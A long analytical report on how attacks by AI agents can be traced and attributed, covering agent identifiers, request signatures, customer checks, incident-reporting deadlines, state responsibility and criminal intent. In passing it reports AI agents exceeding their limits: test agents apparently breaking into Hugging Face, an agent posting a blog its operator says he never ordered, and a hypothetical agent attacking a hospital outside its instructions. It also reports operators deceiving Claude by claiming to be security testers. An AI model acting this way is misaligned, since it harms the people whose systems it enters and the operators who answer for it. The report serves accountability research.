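*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records. In the basic version, the identifier names the system and the instance, and links to the developer's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

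The company running the agent for the user would issue the identifier and send it whenever the agent contacts another service. The operator's name need not be visible. A website might see only the company and the instance, while the authorities could obtain the user's identity.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them when necessary, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. They leave open the hardest question, which is who could ask for the names and on what grounds. *AICID* (2026), a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, instead gives each system a public profile listing its base model and the human operator linked to it.

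Chan, Kolt and their colleagues give the example of a scammer whose agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps on different companies' models, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's identifier with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user, with a warrant if they need one.

The researchers concede that the police could probably do this already by tracing IP addresses through internet providers, so identifiers would mainly save time. The links between identifiers are also easy to break, because a user can copy the instructions from one session into a new one, and the new agent's identifier will then have no recorded parent.

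### Proof of who delegated the task

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not what its operator allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording both by extending OpenID Connect, a standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The operator logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token, a small digital document that refers to the operator's login and the agent's registration. The token can also set an expiry date and limit what the agent may do. A service that receives the token can check with the identity provider that all the parts match.

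If MJ Rathbun's operator had signed a token that allowed the agent only to submit code to open-source projects, the token would support his claim that he had not ordered the blog post. It would not settle the matter, because he could have given the agent other instructions privately, but it would be better evidence than an anonymous statement written afterwards.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, explains why so many of them are built around delegation. An agent has no body and no lasting identity, so engineers treat it as a short-lived piece of software and tie each running copy to a person or organisation. This works well when a stable company runs thousands of short-lived agents, but much less well when the operator is short-lived too, because South and colleagues would let the chain of delegation end at an email account, which a criminal can open for a single job.

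*Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines a biometric check of the operator with cryptographic proof of which program is running, so a stolen password or key would not be enough to use the agent. However, few people would accept a biometric scan for a task as minor as comparing shoe prices, and an attacker could avoid these checks by using an agent outside the system.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

The scheme closest to everyday use is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests. Websites have usually recognised bots by their IP address and the name they send (the user-agent string), but anyone can send a false name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the September version of the draft, describes how bots can sign their requests instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for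 Google.

1. The company running the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request. The signature must cover the name of the site the agent is visiting and the address of the key directory, and the software adds a start and an expiry time.
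3. The website reads the directory's address in the request and fetches the public key, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The website uses the public key to check the signature. If it is valid, the site can attach its own rules to that directory's address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. They add that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, so an operator can abandon one address and set up another. They also advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could then track that person.

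The signature can still supply the link that victims most often lack. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* shows that OpenAI publishes a key directory for the agent and classes it as one that end users can control. A site that received abusive requests signed with one of those keys would know, without a fingerprint or a canary, to send its log to OpenAI, which could look for the user.

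Signatures have gaps even when signers are honest. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to other requests to that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of 24 hours at most. They define no way to revoke a stolen key. Its owner can remove it from the directory, but websites may go on accepting it until they refresh their copies. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a signature also does not prove that a language model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same key.

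### Who signs, and who pretends

Web Bot Auth has been only partly adopted. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added support to its web firewall in November 2025 and lets verified agents through by default (AWS, 2025). Amazon also signs requests from the browser it rents to agents, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) lists Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security among the companies that recognise these signatures. Amazon plans to give each customer its own key once the standard is final, according to AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*. Until then, a website can tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not which customer sent it.

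Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to also keep checking IP addresses. OpenAI still gives site owners only a name and published IP addresses for identifying ChatGPT-User.

Impostors exploit these gaps. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's main AI crawler and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT-User. Nearly 2.4 per cent of the requests claiming to come from Perplexity's crawler were fake. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the fakes in Meta's and ChatGPT's names came to less than 1 per cent of the 7.9 billion agent requests its network handled in January and February.

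DataDome found that websites seldom check the identity a request claims. It sent requests under a false ChatGPT-style name to about 700,000 sites, and 79.7 per cent let them through (*Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far*, 2026).

Investigators should not treat every unverified request as a forgery. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) examined the logs of one small website, where a network provider checked which bots were genuine.

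| Name on the request | Share the provider did not verify | Share unverified and from an unexpected network |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the unverified ChatGPT-User traffic came from OpenAI's usual networks and was probably a duplicate entry for a genuine visit. Someone who counted every unverified request as fake would have concluded that half of ChatGPT's visits were fake. The last column is a better guide, but it can be wrong in both directions, because an attacker can rent a server on the same cloud as the real agent, and a company can move its agents to a new network.

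Signatures would have done little to identify the agents in the cases from the summer of 2026. OpenAI had no reason to sign requests from test agents that were not supposed to be online, and requests that reached a website through urlquery.net would have carried only that service's identity.

### Checking the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they require banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. For AI, a similar check could happen when someone buys access to a model or rents the computers to run one.

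Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would set to catch the development of the most advanced models. Their main concerns were frontier AI and gaps in export controls. An attacker who rents one server to run a downloaded model would fall far below that threshold.

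A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was closer to what investigators need. It would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and keep details such as names, payment methods and IP addresses. The proposal stemmed from a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who used American servers. Such records would remain after a server was deleted, but they would help less with operators who claim to be American, rent servers abroad or break into someone else's cloud account, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing.

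Model providers have introduced their own checks for the work that worries them most. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, security professionals who verify their identity face fewer restrictions on the company's models. Pasquini and colleagues had to go through a special programme to test Claude Opus 5 on their decoys.

This kind of check addresses lies like the one GTG-1002's operators told Claude when they claimed to be security testers. A model can do little to confirm such a claim, but a provider can ask for an identity document and contact the firm. The check also gives investigators a name if a verified customer turns out to be an attacker.

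Know-your-customer (KYC) checks do not help against stolen keys, resold access or open-weight models that operators run themselves. They may therefore push careful attackers towards those routes, which could leave some attackers with weaker models but would also make them harder to identify.

### Reporting an incident

Incident-reporting laws put the duty to report on a model's developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

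The table applies both deadlines to the three dates on which OpenAI learned something important, to show whether such a deadline would have helped Hugging Face, where the break-in began on 11 July 2026. New York's law was not yet in force.

| What OpenAI found | 72 hours would end | 15 days would end |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a burst of scanning from a hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: an intruder in the server supplying its test environments | 8 July | 20 July |
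| 20 July: its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

A deadline counted from 20 July would have made no difference, because OpenAI announced its finding the next day. A 72-hour deadline counted from either of the earlier events would have passed before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline, counted from 5 July, would have fallen on the day the companies found the link themselves.

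The law probably did not cover the earlier events anyway. California's definition focuses on deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A scan and a compromised package server do not obviously qualify, and the theft of some files from Hugging Face may not either.

Even a prompt report would have gone to a state office, which would have had to link it to a break-in at another company. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public might learn as little from them as it did from OpenAI's report to the European Commission on the German wiki.

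A faster search would have required OpenAI to warn possible victims. If OpenAI had published its package server's hostname on 8 July, Hugging Face could have searched its own logs for that name as soon as it discovered the intrusion. A company would be reluctant to publish such details while still cleaning up, but it could share them privately with other security teams. Chan and Wei's group also want a way for people and other agents to report incidents they encounter. That would cover cases such as the matplotlib post, which neither state's law requires developers to report.

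### Refusing agents that do not identify themselves

Honest operators will register, sign and report, but attackers will avoid doing so or use somebody else's identity. Supporters of identifiers reply that services can turn away unidentified agents. Chan and Kolt's group suggest that a telephone company could require an identifier before giving an agent a line, and financial institutions could require one for large payments. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible "two-tiered web", in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

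This argument is persuasive for services that an attacker has to request. A scammer needs phone numbers and a way to receive money, and the companies that supply these can require customers to identify themselves. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a website does not have to request access. The malicious request may look like any other visit, and the site cannot demand a signature from agents unless it can tell them apart from people. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or evasive, because most requests are unsigned. To refuse every unidentified agent, a site would have to make its human visitors identify themselves too.

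Operators on today's web also have an incentive to hide that their bots are AI agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 5.7 per cent of the websites it tested refused a research bot with an unfamiliar name, while about four times as many refused visits under the recognised names of AI agents. Among less popular sites, 3.5 per cent refused the unfamiliar bot, compared with 7.8 to 10.9 per cent for the names of agents that fetch pages for users. Some sites may have refused because they noticed that the names were false. Still, an operator who wants to read a page has a reason to choose a bland name, and signing will become common only if more firewalls reward it as Amazon's does.

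Chan and Kolt's group worry that people who run their own agents could lose access to services, and they point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a possible model. However, an attacker who needs an identifier for a week could get a free automatic one just as easily. Services could distrust new identifiers until they have a good record, but that would put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

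An identifier can also make a bad actor look respectable. Chan and Wei's group cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Presumably, the sites with the most to gain from a seal were the most eager to get one.

Refusing every agent without an identifier would therefore go too far for most of the web. Chan and Kolt's group themselves recommend only limited experiments. They would let such agents use services but limit how fast they can act in high-stakes settings such as payments. That limit would have contained a misconfigured price monitor even if nobody knew whose it was.

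### The case for anonymity

Identifiers create records about people who have done nothing wrong. A long-running personal assistant might book its user's medical appointments, search for jobs and order groceries under one identifier. Chan and Kolt's group warns that companies could combine records of those tasks into a profile, as they do with cookies, and that advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent. Criminals could steal the database that links agents to users, and a government could demand it.

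Chan and Wei's group add that people who fear exposure may be less willing to blow the whistle or express unusual ideas. For example, someone might have an agent send evidence of fraud to several newspapers. If every message could be traced to an identity provider, the source would have to trust that provider, its security and the government it answers to.

Better design can reduce these risks. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only what a service needs to know, such as that a verified adult is responsible for the agent. Services can check these credentials without relying on one identity provider, so no single company has to see every visit. But investigators gain little from a credential unless someone can recover the name behind it, and whoever can do so becomes a target for hackers and for officials with a weak case.

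How much identification is reasonable depends on what the victim needs. A bank that has paid out a fraudulent transfer needs a name it can prove in court. Shambaugh might have been content to reach MJ Rathbun's operator and get the post taken down. A provider or an intermediary could have passed on a takedown request without telling either of them who the other was.

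## How governments attribute, and when a state is responsible

A government that hires hackers will not register their AI agents or sign the agents' requests. To find out who sent the agents, other governments rely largely on their intelligence services, which can collect evidence that victims, security firms and model providers cannot lawfully get.

### What only an intelligence service can see

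Intelligence services can gather evidence that a victim's logs don't contain by intercepting communications, breaking into attackers' own networks, recruiting informants and following money. In 2014 the Dutch service AIVD got into the network of the Russian group APT29. According to a 2018 investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur, it also took over a security camera outside the group's room in Moscow and compared the faces of people going in with those of known Russian intelligence officers.

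The American indictment of 12 Russian military intelligence officers in July 2018 shows how payments and private activity can help with attribution. In June 2016 "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, claimed responsibility for breaking into the Democratic Party's systems. Prosecutors alleged that hours before the claim appeared, someone using a Moscow server run by a Russian military unit had searched the web for phrases it contained. They also alleged that one pool of bitcoin had paid for both a server that hosted the leaked emails and an account used to log in as Guccifer 2.0 on Twitter.

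Much of this evidence would exist even if agents typed every command. A ministry still has to tell somebody what it wants and pay for it. Contractors still boast to win new contracts. The files of the Chinese hacking contractor I-Soon, leaked in 2024, included sales material and employees' complaints about their pay. The sponsor also has to use the information it receives. If stolen emails turn up in a diplomat's briefing, an informant in the diplomat's ministry can report it whether a person or an agent copied them.

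Investigators are more likely to lose evidence from conversations during the operation. In 2022 someone leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang, in which managers assigned work to staff and staff asked for help. A contractor who replaces the staff with agents no longer needs those conversations, and there are fewer people to recruit as informants. The contractor's prompts to the agents may partly make up for the lost evidence, but an intelligence service has to get into the contractor's computer before the contractor wipes it.

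Spying on operators takes time. The Dutch could watch APT29 because the group stayed in one place, but a contractor who works for three weeks may be gone before any service notices. The ministry that hired the contractor will still be there, so spying on likely sponsors looks more promising than chasing each short-lived operator, though it will not help with criminals who have no sponsor.

### Deciding to name someone

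A government that knows who was responsible may say nothing for years. In *Public attribution of cyber intrusions* (2020), the political scientist Florian Egloff separates "sense-making", in which officials work out what happened, from "meaning-making", in which they decide what to tell the public. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Egloff and Max Smeets group what a government should weigh under intelligence, incident severity, geopolitical context, and the actions that would follow.

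These considerations can conflict. Strong intelligence is a reason to attribute an incident publicly, but doing so may reveal how the government got the intelligence, and the attacker may then close off the source. A severe incident creates public pressure for an answer before the evidence is ready. Allies may want to join the accusation, or they may be negotiating with the accused. Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution is not always better, and that a government should have a consistent goal but assess the risks case by case.

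Governments also choose how much to claim when they word an accusation. In July 2021, Western governments jointly responded to the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers. The United States said with a high degree of confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible. The European Union spoke of attacks "from the territory of China" and urged the Chinese authorities not to allow them. The EU's claim requires much less evidence because the EU did not say who gave the orders.

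Outsiders have to judge such claims without seeing the intelligence. They can consider the accuser's record, whether it has a motive to accuse this particular state, and whether anyone else reached the same conclusion independently. Ten allies who sign a statement may all be relying on one country's intercepts, and so add political support but hardly any evidence. A denial is usually even weaker evidence. If a state denies every operation, guilty or not, the likelihood ratio of its denial is close to 1.

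### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Two days later, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI linked the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation that it also blames for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

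AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of a theft in which the hackers used the company's own AI tool. In June, an engineer who developed Binance's wallets (the accounts that hold cryptocurrency) downloaded software that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who was on the wallet team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fake position. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. They emptied the wallets nine days later.

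Binance published this account on 3 November, three days after the FBI had named North Korea. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company was still finding new points of entry at the time of the FBI's announcement, and that its chief executive said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The public case against North Korea therefore did not depend on a full reconstruction of the break-in, and the AI tool seems to have played no part in that case.

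The public evidence comes mainly from cryptocurrency transactions, which are recorded on blockchains, public ledgers that anyone can read. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) named TraderTraitor about 13 hours after the theft began, based on the transactions that followed it. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* reached the same conclusion. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, explains that North Korean hackers have recognisable ways of funding their wallets, making test transactions and laundering the proceeds. A third firm, Elliptic, linked one of the wallets that received Binance's money to the theft of $388 million from the exchange Bitget earlier in 2026.

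The wallet may be the best of these clues. An impostor could copy a laundering routine, but would lose any money sent to a wallet that North Korea controlled. The link still depends on the Bitget attribution being right, and on the wallet belonging to the thieves rather than to a launderer they hired. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly sells stolen funds to Chinese criminal networks, so people who think they are watching North Korea move the money "are actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". Barnhart considers the speed of that sale unusual even among North Korean groups, so it is also a clue. But after the sale, the way the money is laundered reveals less about who stole it.

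Agreement among three firms makes a simple mistake less likely, but they are not three independent sources because they all read the same ledgers.

A state's history also carries some weight. Before the analysts had weighed in, White wrote that North Korea was "very likely" to be behind the theft because it is blamed for almost every crypto theft of that size. This is a reasonable starting probability, but some of the figures behind it are circular. Greig reports Chainalysis' estimates that North Korea accounts for almost 90 per cent of crypto hacking losses in 2026 and for more than $13 billion since 2021. Chainalysis' total up to the end of 2025 was about $6.75 billion, so the newer total must include the Binance theft. It therefore already assumes that North Korea robbed Binance and can't be used as evidence that it did.

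Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor*, quotes passages from what he calls a brief FBI statement. In them, the bureau describes what the thieves were doing with the money and asks companies to block it, but does not explain how it identified them. The FBI did publish a list of the thieves' wallet addresses, which outsiders can check. It may have much more evidence, and its earlier investigations of the same group would have given it plenty of material for comparison.

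North Korea denied involvement in the Binance hack. Kim and Kim (2026), in *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*, quote Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, accusing the United States of "blindly linking" the country to cybercrime. They note that North Korea has mostly denied such accusations in the past, so this denial changes little.

American prosecutors then got a court's permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion from the theft, according to Greig (2026) in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. In *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026), dated 23 November, the Justice Department announced an action to forfeit over $1.1 billion. A forfeiture case generally depends on whether the property came from a crime, so a court could return the money to Binance without deciding whether North Korea took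 it.

Investigators could name a suspect in the theft, despite the AI tool and the destroyed traces, because the thieves had to move billions of dollars in public and had apparently done so before. They would not have such a trail to follow in a case where a spy only read stolen documents.

### When a hacker's act is a state's act

Under international law, showing that North Koreans carried out a hack is not enough to make North Korea responsible for it. The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of binding custom. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Three of the articles cover most hacking cases.

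Article 4 attributes the acts of a state's organs, including its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, to the state. If a military officer hacks a foreign company on duty, the victim's government does not need to show that anyone ordered the attack. Article 5 extends this to people and companies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which international lawyers explain how existing law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of a company that a government has authorised to conduct offensive operations against another state. Under Article 7, the acts of such an officer or company still count as the state's when they exceed instructions.

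Under Article 8, a private person's conduct is attributed to the state if that person was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Much of the argument has been about how much control is required.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that these would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. Even a decisive role in planning the contras' operations and selecting their targets was not enough. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the contras.

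In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control". Under this test, a state controlled an organised armed group if it equipped or financed the group and helped to plan its general military activity, even if it did not direct each operation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice refused to use this test for state responsibility, though it accepted that the test might help to decide whether a war is international. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also uses the effective control test. The legal scholar Scott Shackelford has argued for overall control in cyberspace because victims can rarely prove that a state directed a particular attack. The counterargument is that a state would then be responsible for operations it neither ordered nor knew about.

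The legal category matters even for TraderTraitor, which Chainalysis calls a "cybercrime group" that raises funds for the regime and others describe as state-sponsored. If its members are officers of a North Korean intelligence service, Article 4 applies and the accuser doesn't have to prove that the state ordered the operation. If they are criminals whom the state merely tolerates or taxes, the accuser has to satisfy Article 8.

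### A target nobody named

Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to collect information on foreign energy companies. The contractor rents an AI agent, gives it that goal and leaves it running. While looking for a way into an energy company, the agent breaks into a hospital that uses the same software, copies its files and disables its systems. No person chose the hospital as a target. Is the attack an act of the state?

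The contractor is not a ministry, so Article 4 applies only if the firm depends completely on the state. A firm with other customers would not qualify. Article 5 requires a legal power to act for the government, and a secret contract probably does not confer one, which leaves Article 8.

The Commission's commentary on Article 8 deals with people who go beyond their instructions. The question is whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the person was under the state's effective control, however, the act belongs to the state even when the person ignored an instruction. Applied to the contractor, the answer depends on what the ministry did:

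| The ministry's role | Is the attack on the hospital attributable to the state? |
|---|---|
| It paid for the contractor's tools and gave no instructions | No, though the payment itself may be unlawful |
| It asked for information on energy companies and waited for results | Doubtful: the hospital was outside the request, but the agent attacked it to get what the ministry wanted |
| It asked for data from any foreign organisation with a certain flaw | Probably: the instruction covered the hospital without naming it |
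| It followed the agent's work and could redirect or stop it | Probably: this is close to effective control |

So the fact that no human chose the target does not settle whether the state is responsible. A broad instruction can cover a target nobody thought of, just as an order to sink every ship in a harbour covers ships the admiral has never heard of. But it is hard to prove what the instruction was. In the second row, a single line in a contract or a chat could decide the case, but only an intelligence service or a leak is likely to reveal it.

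The overall control test might not help the victim either. The tribunal in *Tadić* applied it only to organised groups with a hierarchy. For individuals, it required specific instructions from the state or the state's later public approval. A contractor using AI agents can now do alone what once needed a group, so the rule for individuals might apply instead.

### Is the agent a tool?

That analysis assumes that the agent is the contractor's tool, so whatever it does counts as the contractor's conduct. If the agent were itself an actor, the victim would have to prove two relationships, one between the ministry and the contractor and another between the contractor and the agent. The second might not hold if the agent picked its own target.

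Scholars have mostly discussed this question for weapons. Bérénice Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023) examines a state's responsibility both for how its armed forces use AI and for developing or buying a system without ensuring that it can comply with the law. The second ground is useful when nobody can explain why a system chose its target, because the breach lies in decisions people made beforehand.

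In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023), Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, since a commander still authorises its use. But Pacholska makes an exception for systems that could change their own rules of operation, and suggests treating them much like organs of the state that deploys them. The state would then be responsible for them even when they exceeded their instructions.

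Rebecca Crootof is less satisfied with existing law. Her paper *War Torts* (2016) argues that an autonomous weapon can cause serious wrongs that nobody intended, leaving no individual to punish, and proposes a separate system under which states would have to pay for the harm.

All three would hold a state answerable for a weapon that its own soldiers deploy, so they disagree less than they appear to. The contractor's rented agent is a harder case. Pacholska's suggestion would not cover an agent that no state fielded, and a duty to pay would help the hospital only if it could show whose agent it was. Treating the agent as a tool seems the better rule here, because otherwise a contractor could escape responsibility by supervising the agent less. The main difficulty would then be linking the contractor to the ministry, a problem that predates AI.

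### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

A victim state that cannot prove who gave the orders may still have a claim against the state whose territory was used. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty of due diligence to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. A state that knows its territory is being used for such an operation must take feasible measures to end it. The manual's experts did not think that a state must monitor all its networks to prevent attacks.

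Governments disagree about whether this is binding law in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it is. Britain and Israel have questioned whether states have done enough to establish such a rule. A UN group of government experts included a similar commitment in its 2015 report, but as a voluntary norm.

Under this duty, the victim only has to show where the operation came from and that the government there knew and failed to act. It does not have to identify the hacker or prove that anyone ordered the operation. But an agent may finish in hours, before anyone can notify that government, and the rented server may be in a country with no connection to the operator. The duty is therefore more useful against a state that shelters the same contractor for months than against one that hosted a server for an afternoon.

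### Why there is no agreed standard of proof

The International Law Commission left questions of evidence out of its articles, and the International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. The Court has required fully conclusive evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, and has used less demanding language in other cases.

*Oil Platforms* (2003) shows how high the standard of proof can be. The United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched those of known Iranian mines. The International Court of Justice found the evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive. Matching techniques from a shared AI framework are weaker evidence than matching serial numbers on a weapon.

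Few accusations of hacking will reach the court, because it can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Accusers therefore mostly judge their own evidence. The American and British governments have said that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* found too little state practice to support such a duty. The UN experts' 2015 report says that accusations against states should be substantiated, but does not specify how. Governments that rely on secret sources have little reason to accept a stricter standard, although the states they accuse have good reason to want one.

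*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes a middle course, in which states that publicly accuse others would have to give enough evidence for outsiders to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The FBI's list of wallet addresses partly meets this standard, since other analysts can trace the money themselves. The standard would be much harder to meet in the hospital case, where the decisive evidence might be one message from a ministry to its contractor, and publishing it could reveal the informant who passed it on.

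## Courts: proving who did it, and who pays when nobody is found

Unlike a government that accuses another state, prosecutors and victims seeking compensation have to convince a court. They also need a particular defendant, because a court cannot try an activity cluster. If investigators never find the operator, the victim may still be able to get money from someone else connected with the attack.

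### From an account to a person

Suppose a provider's records show that someone started an attacking agent over the internet connection of a flat that two brothers share. The records identify the flat but not the brother. Prosecutors usually use other evidence to show which brother did it, such as an agent framework on his laptop, a payment from his bank card or messages in which he boasts about the attack.

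They can also use timing. Before the FBI arrested the hacker Jeremy Hammond in 2012, its officers watched his home in Chicago and compared his comings and goings with the times when their suspect was online. AI agents weaken this kind of evidence, because an operator can start one and be elsewhere with witnesses when it breaks into a bank's network. An alibi for the time of the break-in therefore proves little. The times when a person gave the agent instructions are more useful, as with GTG-1002's office hours.

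In the BOSSAI case, Taiwanese prosecutors will have to show what each of the three suspects contributed to a platform whose agents entered most of the commands. Many countries' laws on joint crimes make this easier, since people who plan a crime together can all be guilty of it, no matter who typed a particular command.

### Intent when the agent chose the target

Most hacking laws also require intent. Under the main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Justice Department policy says prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

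Not having picked the victim is a weak defence for an operator who tells an agent to break into any company with a certain flaw. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. An American precedent involves Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from one machine to another and overloaded thousands of them. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter computers without permission, and the law at the time did not require proof that he also intended the damage.

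It is much harder to convict an operator who asked for something lawful. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody at the company told the agents to hack anyone. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI's reports would read like a criminal confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was but leaves out the problem Bailey raises, since an employee has intentions that a prosecutor can prove.

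Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that companies can no longer claim ignorance now that such hacks have happened several times. But knowing that an agent might break in is closer to recklessness, or consciously taking a serious risk, than to intending a break-in. Under the CFAA, recklessly causing damage is a crime only if the person gained access intentionally. Kajunju's argument is therefore more useful in a civil case, where a claimant can win by proving carelessness.

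The FBI seems unlikely to test the question soon. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes.

Malicious operators can exploit this gap by claiming that the agent acted on its own. The best evidence against that claim is often how the operator responded to what the agent did. If an agent reports that it has copied a bank's customer files and the operator tells it to continue, a jury can infer intent even if the first prompt was innocent.

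### Getting the records across a border

Investigators who need prompts from a foreign provider have traditionally asked its government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take months. The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, applicable since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order straight to a provider's representative in another. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, explain who can order what:

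| What investigators want | Who must approve it | For which offences |
|---|---|---|
| To have records preserved for 60 days, with a possible 30 more | A prosecutor or a judge | Any |
| Subscriber details, or data used only to identify a user | A prosecutor or a judge | Any |
| Traffic data, or content such as prompts | A judge | Those carrying a possible sentence of at least three years, and certain others, mainly attacks on computer systems |

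The provider normally has ten days to hand over the data. In an emergency, such as an attack on infrastructure that puts lives in danger, it has eight hours. Fines for refusing can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. For traffic data and content, the authorities in the provider's chosen member state also receive notice and can object, for example to protect press freedom. Many of these notices will go to Ireland. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence* (2026) puts the country at the centre of the system because so many large technology companies are based there.

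Ten days is fast for an international request, but investigators may have to make several requests in sequence. Suppose a Spanish clinic takes two weeks to discover a break-in. The police order records from the company that hosted the attacking server, and ten days later those records lead them to a reseller of model access. The reseller takes another ten days to name the model provider. The police's order therefore reaches the provider 34 days after the attack, and if the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the evidence is gone. The police could not have sent a preservation order to the provider earlier because they did not know which provider was involved.

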